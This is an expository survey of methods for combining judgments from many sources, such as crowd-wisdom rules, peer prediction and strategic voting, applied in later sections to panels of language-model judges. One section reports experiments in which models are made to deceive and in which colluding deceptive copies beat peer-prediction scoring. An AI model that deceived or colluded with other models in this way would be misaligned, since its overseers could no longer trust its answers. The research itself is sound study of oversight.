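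Procaccia and colleagues show that an observer with a large enough group doesn't need to know the network. In their model, each conversation gives an independent, normally distributed estimate of each alternative's quality, and voters rank the alternatives by averaging the estimates from their conversations. Rules based on pairwise majorities, such as the Kemeny rule, then recover the true ranking with a probability that approaches 1 as the group grows, on any network. This works because voters with few conversations share errors with only a few others, and voters with many conversations are individually accurate.

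This result requires that voters with many conversations don't give too much weight to any one conversation. If some estimates are noisier than others, rules based on pairwise majorities still work, but some rules that work with equal noise fail, including the one that selects the most common ranking. The conversations must also be independent. If the same rumour reached all of them, even voters with hundreds of conversations would repeat its mistakes, and a larger group would make the wrong answer more certain to win.

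## Using sources' predictions of one another's answers

When most sources make the same mistake, an observer can't detect it from their votes alone. But the sources may know something about how common the mistake is, and the observer can use this knowledge by asking a second question. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give it. The proposed rule selects the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people give than respondents predict on average.

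One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it is a large and historic city. Those who say no probably know the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while people who say no expect to be in the minority. The average predicted share of yes answers is therefore higher than the actual share, so the rule correctly selects no.

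Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that 90% of people say yes if it is true and 65% if it is false. The respondents know these figures, but the observer doesn't. Most people say yes either way, so the observer can't use the majority answer to tell whether the claim is true.

By Bayes' theorem, somebody whose evidence favours yes gives the claim a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.65) = 0.581, and somebody whose evidence favours no gives it 0.1/(0.1 + 0.35) = 0.222. They predict these shares of yes:

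- people who say yes: 0.581 × 90% + 0.419 × 65% = 79.5%
- people who say no: 0.222 × 90% + 0.778 × 65% = 70.6%

If the claim is false, 65% of people make the first prediction and 35% make the second, so on average they predict that 76% will say "yes". Only 65% do, so "no" is more common than predicted and the rule selects it. If the claim is true, the average prediction is 79% but 90% say "yes", so the rule selects "yes".

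### Why votes and confidence are not enough

An observer might hope to find the answer by asking people how confident they are. The table compares the false claim above with a true one.

| | First claim | Second claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand that the claim is true | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Share of yes if it is true | 90% | 65% |
| Share of yes if it is false | 65% | 28% |
| Correct answer | no | yes |
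| Actual share of yes | 65% | 65% |
| Probability of truth, according to people who say yes | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Probability of truth, according to people who say no | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Average predicted share of yes | 76% | 45% |

The two claims have different correct answers but the same votes and confidence levels, so only the predictions distinguish them. Prelec and colleagues prove that, for every possible answer, an observer can construct a case with the same votes and confidence levels in which that answer is correct. This holds even with unlimited votes and perfectly calculated probabilities.

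Their construction requires that no group of respondents completely rules out an answer, and it lets the observer choose the prior probability. An observer who knew that the claim's prior probability was 0.5 could reject the second column. In *Identifiable information structures*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2020) characterise the settings in which an observer can determine the state from the distribution of people's forecasts without knowing how their evidence arises.

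### Why the surprisingly popular answer is correct

For two possible answers, the proof first shows that each answer is more common in the world where it is correct than in the other world. This follows from Bayes' theorem, because people who give an answer consider it more probable than people who don't. Each respondent's prediction of an answer's share is a weighted average of that answer's shares in the two worlds. The correct answer's actual share is the higher of the two, so nobody predicts more than that, and everyone who is uncertain which world is the actual one predicts less.

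In the example, both predictions, 70.6% and 79.5%, lie between 65% and 90%, the figures for the two worlds. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021) states this ordering as a theorem for two worlds and two kinds of evidence. The argument needs only one question and doesn't require most people to be right.

The method requires respondents to share a common prior, know how often people give each answer in each world, and apply Bayes' theorem correctly. Their private evidence must come from the same distribution and be independent given the state. The proof also assumes an unlimited number of respondents.

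The rule still selects the correct answer under some departures from this ideal. If respondents consider only the world they think more likely, those who say yes predict 90% and those who say no predict 65%. For the false claim, the average prediction is 81%, and the rule still selects no. Some respondents may instead find the task too hard and predict an even split, which moves the result towards the majority's answer. In the example, the rule would wrongly select yes if more than 43% of respondents did this.

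The rule can also overturn a correct majority when respondents mispredict one another's answers. Suppose 90% correctly answer "yes" to an easy question, but respondents predict on average that 95% will. "No" is then surprisingly popular, at 10% against a predicted 5%, so the rule wrongly selects it. Someone who wants a particular answer to win could also submit a dishonestly low prediction for it, which is one reason to pay respondents for honesty.

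Even perfect predictions don't help detect misleading evidence that everyone shares. Suppose the sources in the earlier rumour example know how often each of them repeats the rumour correctly. When the rumour supports a claim, 90% say yes and the average prediction is 76%, so the rule returns the rumour, as a majority vote would. Prelec and colleagues claim only that their rule finds the best answer given the available evidence, and they suggest wording questions accordingly.

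### More than two answers

When there are more than two answers, several may be more common than predicted. Prelec and colleagues therefore divide each answer's actual share by the share that respondents would have expected before they had any private evidence, which the observer can calculate from the predictions. In the example, people who say no predict 70.6% yes, and people who say yes predict 20.5% no. The ratio of these figures is 3.44, so the expected shares were 77.5% yes and 22.5% no. For the false claim, dividing the actual shares by the expected shares gives 0.84 for yes and 1.56 for no.

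By Bayes' theorem, each result is proportional to the probability that the people giving that answer assign to the *correct* answer. The rule thus finds the group that would be least surprised by the truth, without knowing what the truth is. It then adopts that group's answer. This works if the people who choose an answer always give it a higher probability than people who choose any other answer do. Prelec and colleagues give a case that violates this condition:

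| Answer chosen | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| b | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| c | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If a is correct, the people who chose b would be the least surprised, because they gave it a probability of 0.45. The rule therefore selects b.

Asking for beliefs as well as predictions avoids this problem. In the example with two worlds, a person who gives the claim probability q predicts that a share 65% + 25% × q of people will answer yes. An observer can plot people's predictions against their beliefs, extend the line to q = 0 and q = 1, and read off the shares of yes in the two worlds, 65% and 90%. Libgober (2021) develops this regression approach in *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* to find out how people's evidence depends on the state.

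Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, apply the same linearity to any finite number of states. Everyone reports a belief, and some people also predict the population's average belief. Let t be the average probability that people give the claim if it is true, and f the average if it is false. In the example, one prediction from each side gives two equations:

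- somebody who says yes: 0.581t + 0.419f = 0.507
- somebody who says no: 0.222t + 0.778f = 0.475

The solution is t = 0.54 and f = 0.46. If the claim is false, the actual average belief is 0.46, which matches f. With L states, the observer needs predictions from L people whose beliefs are linearly independent.

Chen and colleagues prove that this method recovers the state in a large population if different states produce different average beliefs and nobody's evidence is conclusive. Given the state, each person's evidence must also be nearly independent of almost everyone else's. They say this condition would fit poorly if everyone drew their political beliefs from the same few noisy news sources. The method tolerates mistaken individual beliefs as long as the errors don't add up to too much across the population. The observer could instead ask people directly what the average belief would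 be if the claim were true, but Chen and colleagues cite extensive evidence that people struggle with such hypothetical questions.

### Experiments with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 questions of four kinds, counting a question once for each group that was asked it. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

| Task | Questions | Respondents | Errors compared with majority vote |
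|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 50 | 51 in MIT business classes, 32 Princeton students, 33 others from MIT | 48% fewer |
| General knowledge | 80 | 39 online workers | 14% fewer |
| Whether skin lesions are malignant | 80 | 25 dermatologists | – |
| Whether artworks cost over $30,000 | 90 | 20 art professionals, 20 MIT graduate students | – |

The paper gives no separate percentages for the lesions and artworks. But in each of the seven groups, the rule had the highest Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement with the truth beyond chance. Where the paper also measured confidence, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

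The size of these gains depends on the choice of questions. Every question about capitals named the state's largest city, which invites the mistake about Philadelphia. Prelec and colleagues chose the general knowledge questions so that the majority in pilot tests was wrong about half the time. Even so, the improvement was small. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of these questions, so the rule seldom disagreed with the majority.

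The artworks illustrate a different kind of shared bias. Respondents know that expensive works are rare, so each leans towards a low price, and a majority vote counts this shared knowledge again for every person. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it cost more than $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrected this by requiring only about 25% of the votes to judge a work expensive.

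Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, adapt the surprisingly popular rule to rankings. With five alternatives, the original rule would require people to predict how often others would choose each of 120 possible orders, so they combine partial votes and partial predictions instead. Chen and colleagues asked people to forecast price ranges for NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, and found that their own method outperformed both majority voting and the surprisingly popular rule. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model of Crowd Wisdom* also uses people's predictions about others. It can be applied to a single question, and can estimate respondents' expertise when there are several.

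### Predicting one language model's answer from another's

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies related ideas to language models, using conditional frequencies in place of predictions. It calculates how often one model gives each answer when another gives a particular answer, based on their answers to many unverified questions.

Used this way, the surprisingly popular rule does worse than a majority vote. The case of two possible answers shows why. The rule weights each model's vote by 1 minus the model's net agreement, which is the rate at which it agrees with another model minus the rate at which it disagrees, averaged over the other models. If the models err independently and are better than chance, the most accurate ones agree with the others most, so the rule gives them the least weight.

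Ai and colleagues propose *inverse surprising popularity*, which calculates what each model's vote would have predicted if the model had given a different answer. With two answers, this changes the weight to 1 plus the average. In their example, two models are always right and two guess. The inverse rule is then always right, while a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right with probability 7/8 and the surprisingly popular rule with probability 3/4.

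They prove that the correct answer's expected lead is at least as large under the inverse rule as under majority voting, and at least as large under majority voting as under the surprisingly popular rule. A larger expected lead doesn't necessarily mean more correct decisions. If all models are equally accurate and there are two answers, the three rules give every model the same weight and make the same choices. But in a simulation with two answers and model accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the inverse rule was right 90.5% of the time, majority voting 85.1% and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%.

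One can also use the agreement rates to estimate each model's accuracy, then weight its votes by log-odds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, all released in 2024.

| Task | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two AI answers is better | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| Four-option exam questions | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
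| Who will leave a maternal health programme | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

The gains over majority voting are real but small, and on the exam questions the best single model beat every combination. Finding out which model is best would require verified answers.

### What this work assumes about independence

In their main theorems, Ai and colleagues assume that the models' answers are independent given the correct answer. They then relax this assumption by letting questions differ in difficulty, so that all models do worse on hard questions, and by assuming independence only within a single question. The result about expected leads still holds. But the extension assumes that no question is so misleading that a model does worse than guessing, and that all wrong answers to a question are equally likely. This excludes questions like the one about Philadelphia, for which Prelec and colleagues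 designed their rule.

Real models do share particular wrong answers. Ai and colleagues collected 13,886 exam questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. The majority answer was right on 17% of these questions, and using the estimated weights raised this to only 25%.

Replacing people's predictions with calculated frequencies also loses the main advantage of the original method, which is that people can predict from knowledge their votes don't reveal. The frequencies come from the same reports as the votes. They can help estimate the models' accuracies, as covariances do, but they can't distinguish the truth from a rumour that all the models repeat.

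Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, consider conditional independence implausible for AI judges, which often share training data, designs and prompts, so they model the dependence directly. In one of their examples, every judge says yes half the time whatever the state. If the state is yes, most judges give the same answer, which may be yes or no, and if the state is no, they split about evenly. An observer who assumes independence learns nothing about the state, however many judges there are. An observer who knows that the judges tend to agree when the state is yes can infer yes whenever the vote is lopsided, and will almost always be right if the panel is large enough.

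## Sources that choose what to report

A dishonest witness can adapt to whatever method the observer uses, which a faulty medical test can't do. Suppose that a share q of a large group knows the truth and always reports the opposite, while the others are honest and independently right with probability p. The expected share of correct votes is (1 − q)p, so a large majority is almost certain to be right if

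(1 − q)p > 1/2

If p is 0.8, this requires q to be below 0.375.

Above that level, an observer who knew q and p could try following the minority. With q = 0.45, for example, only 44% of votes are correct. But the liars could respond by telling the truth 13% of the time. Half of all votes would then be yes whichever answer was correct, so the vote count on a single question would carry no information.

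Hostile sources have less power when they don't know the truth. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) studies sensors that each send a yes or a no to a central computer. A hostile sensor can only reverse its own reading, which is no more accurate than an honest sensor's. If hostile sensors reverse a yes with probability u and a no with probability v, the reports become useless when the hostile share reaches 1/(u + v). This share is smallest, at one half, when they reverse every reading. Any given report is as likely to be reversed as not at that point, because nobody knows which sensors are hostile.

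Reports on many claims can expose consistent liars through their negative covariances with honest sources, provided that the honest sources are in the majority.

This no longer works when there are as many liars as honest sources. Suppose half of all claims are true and 50 sources are right about 80% of them. Another 50 have equally accurate readings but report the opposite, so they are right about 20%. The same reports would fit a world in which each claim has the opposite truth value and the two groups have swapped roles. This is label swapping again, but because the groups are the same size, the observer has no reason to prefer either world.

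A single verified claim would almost certainly settle the matter, since about 40 of the honest sources would be right about it and only about 10 of the liars. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) generalises this idea to data in which honest sources may be a minority. An algorithm lists candidate answers, and the observer uses verified data to choose among them. The number of verified points needed grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates.

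*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) shows that a fixed number of verified answers can be enough even when very few sources are reliable, provided each source judges many items. In one application, a shop has a large set of customer preferences and wants to know those of one demographic group, but its records don't show who belongs to the group. If the shop learns the group's preferences for a few randomly chosen items, it can estimate the group's preferences for all the others.

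### Voting against one's own evidence

Even voters who all want the correct answer may have reason to misreport their evidence. A vote changes the result only when the other votes leave it undecided, so a rational voter should ask what would probably be true in that situation. Austen-Smith and Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that sincere voting, in which people vote for what their own evidence supports, may therefore not be a *Nash equilibrium*. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy.

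Suppose three people decide by majority vote whether a claim is true, and the claim is initially as likely to be true as false. Each person's evidence independently favours the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. Favourable evidence multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 2.25, and unfavourable evidence divides them by 6. If the other two vote according to their evidence, the third vote matters only when they disagree. In that case, even if the third person's evidence is favourable, the odds are 2.25 × 2.25 / 6 = 0.84, so the claim is probably false. The third person should therefore vote no whatever their evidence, which raises the group's accuracy to 82.5%, from 81% when all three follow their evidence.

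The voting rule causes the problem here. If accepting a claim required all three votes, sincere voting would be an equilibrium, and the group would be right 83.3% of the time. When voters share the same aim, the strategies that make the group most accurate always form an equilibrium, because any change that helped one voter would also make the group more accurate. Strategic voting therefore doesn't by itself undermine Condorcet's conclusion about large majorities.

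Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argue that requiring a unanimous verdict may lead juries to make many errors, both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent defendants. Suppose 12 jurors each have evidence that is right with probability 0.8, guilt and innocence are initially equally likely, and the jurors want to convict only if the probability of guilt is above 0.9. If everyone else votes according to their own evidence, a juror with evidence of innocence can affect the verdict only when the other 11 have evidence of guilt. The odds of guilt are then 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one, so this juror should vote to convict.

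If every juror reasons this way, a vote to convict becomes weaker evidence of guilt. In the symmetric equilibrium, jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict with probability s, which makes the odds of guilt in the decisive case exactly 9 to 1:

(0.2/0.8) × ((0.8 + 0.2s) / (0.2 + 0.8s))¹¹ = 9

The solution is s = 0.58. The table compares the results with those under a rule that requires only seven votes to convict, where sincere voting is an equilibrium.

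| Votes needed and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 12, sincere | about 4 in a billion | 93.1% |
| 12, strategic | 0.69% | 65.5% |
| 7, sincere | 0.39% | 1.9% |

As the jury grows, the probability of convicting an innocent defendant under unanimity approaches 0.84%, and the probability of acquitting a guilty one approaches 69.7%. Under majority rule, both approach zero. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) explains the difference through the juror whose vote is decisive. Under majority rule, a decisive juror can infer that many others have stronger evidence of guilt and many have weaker. Under unanimity, a few jurors with weak evidence of guilt are enough to acquit, however large the jury is.

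Experiments partly support the theory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six people under majority rule and unanimity, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as predicted. The group decisions fitted the theory less well, because unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found that people behaved differently when voting one after another than when voting at the same time, although in theory the counterintuitive results should hold in both cases.

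Real jurors also talk to each other, and a hung jury may lead to a new trial. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds these features to the model and identifies conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium. Under these conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. Whether real juries meet them depends partly on how much they discuss the evidence. Feddersen told Chen (*Judging the Jury Vote*, 2002) that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

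### Experts with an interest in the decision

An expert who wants a different decision from the observer may know the truth and still be unable to communicate it. Crawford and Sobel analysed this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose an adviser knows how much money a project needs, while the funder knows only that every amount from zero to £1 million is equally likely. The funder wants to pay exactly what the project needs, and the adviser wants the funder to pay £100,000 more. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the actual payment and the one they prefer.

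The funder can't correct for the known bias by subtracting it, because the adviser would then exaggerate by £200,000 instead of £100,000. But the adviser can credibly say whether the project needs more or less than £300,000. The funder then pays the average for that range, £650,000 or £150,000. If the project needs exactly £300,000, the adviser would like £400,000, which is halfway between the two payments. The adviser therefore prefers the lower payment when the project needs less than £300,000 and the higher one when it needs more, and so has no reason to lie.

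If the bias is a fraction b of the whole range, the adviser can distinguish N ranges only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

A bias of £10,000 allows seven ranges, while a bias of £250,000 or more makes any informative report impossible.

A second expert can remove this limit when the decision has more than one part. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that two experts can reveal the state completely if their biases point in different directions. Suppose the funder must set budgets for roads and schools. An engineer wants too much spent on roads, and a teacher wants too much spent on schools, but both know what each budget should be. The funder asks the engineer about schools and the teacher about roads. Neither expert wants to distort the budget they are asked about, and neither can affect the other budget, so both do best by answering honestly.

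The general method is to ask each expert about a quantity that their bias doesn't affect. If the engineer wants to move money from schools to roads, the funder can ask the engineer for the total of the two budgets. If the teacher wants to increase both budgets equally, the funder can ask the teacher for the difference between them. The funder can then calculate both budgets from these two answers, however large the biases are.

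This solution can fail if the sources collude or their information is noisy. If the engineer and the teacher each want an extra £100,000 for their own project, they could agree to overstate the other's needs by £50,000. Each would then be £50,000 from their preferred figure on both budgets instead of £100,000 on one, which halves their squared loss. The engineer also has a reason to exaggerate if the teacher's information about roads is imperfect and the two budgets tend to be high together, because the engineer's report on schools then affects the funder's estimate for roads.

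Battaglini's result also relies on an unlimited range of possible states. With a limited range, the two reports may be incompatible, and the funder may not know who lied. Ambrus and Takahashi showed in 2008 that complete revelation can then be impossible if the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions.

### Paying for honest reports without knowing the truth

If the observer can eventually check the answer, they can use a *proper scoring rule* to reward honest reports. For example, a source who assigns probability r to a claim could receive 1 − (1 − r)² if it is true and 1 − r² if it is false. The source's expected payment is highest when r is the probability they believe.

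Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, replace the unknown truth with another source's report. They call this method *peer prediction*. In the running example, B accepts 73.5% of the claims that A accepts and 37.9% of those that A rejects. The observer, who must know these figures, turns A's report into a prediction of B's and pays A according to its accuracy. If B is honest, A's expected payments are:

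| A's actual judgment | A reports yes | A reports no |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| no | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Honest reporting and always saying yes are both equilibria. If B always says yes, A's best response is to do the same, because reporting yes gives the highest predicted probability that B says yes. A would then receive 0.93 for every claim, compared with an average of 0.79 when both are honest, and B would gain too. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) calls the original method fragile because uninformative equilibria can reward sources at least as much as honest ones.

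In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a remedy that uses several claims. A receives 1 for agreeing with B on the same claim, but loses 1 if A's report on a second claim matches B's report on a third. If both always say yes, the reward and penalty cancel. If both are honest, they agree on 69.2% of shared claims and 52.4% of unrelated ones, so the average payment is 0.168, half the covariance of their reports (0.336). The payment would be the same if both reversed every report, because they would agree just as often.

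A payment based on covariance can also reward a shared error. The sources that repeated a rumour had a covariance of 0.64, so each would earn 0.32. Yet they were right only 66% of the time, compared with 86% for A and 76% for B. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2020) assumes conditional independence for this reason. It adds that if sources can coordinate using side information, no method that lacks the true answers can guarantee honest predictions.

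The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec introduced in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), doesn't require the observer to know how the reports are related. It asks for the same answers and predictions as the surprisingly popular rule, and pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. The payment for an answer is

log(actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

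with a separate payment for accurate predictions. In the earlier example, 90% of people accept a claim if it is true and 65% if it is false. If everyone else is honest, a person whose evidence favours no expects to earn 0.15 by saying no and −0.09 by saying yes. Someone whose evidence favours yes expects 0.01 for yes and −0.27 for no. If everybody says yes and predicts that everybody will, the payment is log(1/1) = 0. Honest answers earn 0.04 on average, and the observer can make the penalties for imperfect predictions small enough for honesty to pay more overall.

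*Surrogate Scoring Rules* aims to make honesty the best strategy whatever the other sources do. It scores a forecast against another source's report and corrects for that source's errors, much as the Rogan-Gladen correction does for prevalence. Let T be the score a forecast would receive if the claim were true, and F the score if it were false. With A as the other source, the payments are:

- if A says yes: (0.8T − 0.1F) / 0.7
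- if A says no: (0.9F − 0.2T) / 0.7

For a true claim, A says yes with probability 0.9, so the expected payment is exactly T. For a false claim, it is F.

The observer can estimate the error rates from how often one, two and three randomly chosen sources say yes, using the same principle as the three-source method. The label-swapping ambiguity remains, so the observer must also know whether more or less than half of the claims are true. With enough sources and claims, honesty is the best strategy as long as the other reports are somewhat informative on average. If everyone else gives the same uninformative answer, honesty scores at least as well as any other strategy, but not necessarily better. The guarantee also assumes that each source uses the same strategy for every claim. In tests on 14 sets of human forecasts, these scores correlated more strongly than other peer prediction scores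 with scores based on the true answers.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to written answers. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, calculates how probable one model's answer is before and after seeing another's. The score for the answer that the expert sees is

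log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

An answer scores zero if it doesn't help the expert predict the other answer. If all the models have the same prior expectations, answering honestly is an equilibrium in which each model's expected score is at least as high as in any other equilibrium.

The main training experiment used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of its lost accuracy. The expert had 135 million parameters, yet this training worked better than using the verdicts of an AI judge with 7 billion.

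Qiu and colleagues also compared honest models with copies instructed to deceive. AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. They suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so its predictions depend more on whether the answer it is given is honest. But success varied with the pairing of models. The honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with one small expert and on only 44% with another pairing.

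A high score also does not guarantee a correct answer. The correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, −0.04 with 3 billion and −0.16 with 7 billion. It was 0.24 for an AI judge with 7 billion parameters. Correlations with a yes-or-no measure tend to be low, and averaging over whole subjects gave a correlation of 0.50. Even so, the negative results mean that users would need some verified answers to choose a suitable expert, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

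The theory covers a model that deceives alone, but not models that collude. In one test with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one copy was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. Most of these experiments used prompts to make models deceive. Qiu and colleagues found a similar advantage for weak experts against a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people. They describe protection against collusion as an open problem.

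## Panels of language models as sources

Language models can make the same mistakes without colluding, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. A panel of models from different companies might still be closer to independent than several copies of one model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are with multiple-choice exam questions that have known answers.

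On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Some of this agreement would occur even between unrelated models, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If one wrong option attracted 70% of mistakes and two others 15% each, two unrelated models that both answered wrongly would choose the same option 53.5% of the time. Whatever the cause of the agreement, a wrong option chosen by most of the panel wins the vote.

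Pairs of models from the same company agreed on mistakes 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a model from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

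Shared mistakes also distort the scores that AI judges give. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80% of questions and marks another model correct whenever their answers match. A weaker model is right on 60% of questions, and both are right on 55%, so both are wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge accepts 64% of the weaker model's answers. With the same rate of matching mistakes, a stronger model that is right on 90%, and right together with the judge on 77%, scores only about 81%. Kim and colleagues found that real models used as judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

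### Nine judges with about two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how such correlations affect a majority vote. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, a judge reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, a judge chooses the better of two explanations for a pair of observations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset, in roughly equal groups of low, moderate and high disagreement among people. One hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the most common label as the truth.

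Kohli also tested the panel on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge chooses the better of two AI answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

| | MNLI (main dataset) | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
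| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

For the last row, Kohli estimated each judge's error matrix separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, then simulated independent votes from these matrices. The prediction therefore already accounts for some items being harder than others, at least to the extent that human disagreement reflects difficulty.

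On the main dataset, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, judges with the same accuracies would all have been right on about 29 items and almost never all wrong. The nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 90.9% of these verdicts were correct, compared with more than 99.9% expected with independent errors. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the other items.

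Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation. It averaged 0.389 between families and about 0.44 within them, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60. The effective number fell to 1.93 when Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, and to 1.94 when the judges reasoned step by step. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels barely changed it.

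On the main dataset, six of the panel's judges each lowered the accuracy of its majority vote. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would have raised accuracy the most, by 1.3 percentage points.

### Why weighting the votes barely helped

Kohli next gave each judge a weight equal to its accuracy, measured against the human labels on other items. On the main dataset this raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. The judges' accuracies ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%, so their weights were too similar for the four best judges to outvote the other five. The weights could change the result only on the 11 items where the vote was tied.

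The Dawid-Skene algorithm, which estimates reliability without human labels, scored 70.7% on the main dataset, worse than a simple majority vote. Like the three-source method in the rumour example, it can treat a shared bias as the truth. These judges shared a tendency to see contradictions where there were none, which was the most common mistake on about half of the 51 items that they all got wrong.

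The best result for either method came on AlphaNLI, where Dawid-Skene raised accuracy from the majority's 88.7% to 89.5%. This closed 11% of the 7.6-point gap between the majority's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which used the measured correlations to choose the weights, closed 21% of the corresponding gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points.

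Kohli concludes that the problem is the correlated votes rather than the algorithm, and that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote. The first claim fits these results, but the second is too strong. The effective number describes the average of equally weighted votes, so it sets no limit for a rule that also uses the pattern of agreement. Kohli also did not test the models of dependence described below.

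### Human labels as the standard of truth

These correlations depend on which answers count as errors. In the three language datasets, a majority vote determines the reference label. If that label were wrong on some items, nine infallible judges would all be marked wrong on exactly those items, and their errors would look perfectly correlated. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got "wrong", 22 had a reference label that fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen.

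However, ambiguous items can't explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. It was lower on RewardBench, which has fixed answers, than on any of the three language datasets. Kim and colleagues' exam questions also have objective answers, although their study measured agreement on mistakes rather than the accuracy of a vote.

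Comparing the models with people helps show how much of the correlation comes from the items themselves. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item in the main dataset and calculated that they were worth 5.8 effective votes. These labels were independent within each item, so they were worth fewer than ten votes only because some items were harder than others. The effective number of votes therefore partly measures difficulty, but nine models still provided less than half as many as ten people. Some items may also be easy for people but hard for every model, which would cause the models to make errors on the same items.

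### Newer models and better-chosen panels

Several of Kohli's judges are now old models. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement on the same three language datasets with 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The effective numbers were 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00. On MNLI, this implies an average error correlation of about 0.49, higher than in the older panel. The majority vote of all 32 was right on 68.6% of MNLI items, and the best single model on 72.0%. The majority beat the best model only on SNLI, by 86.5% to 85.3%.

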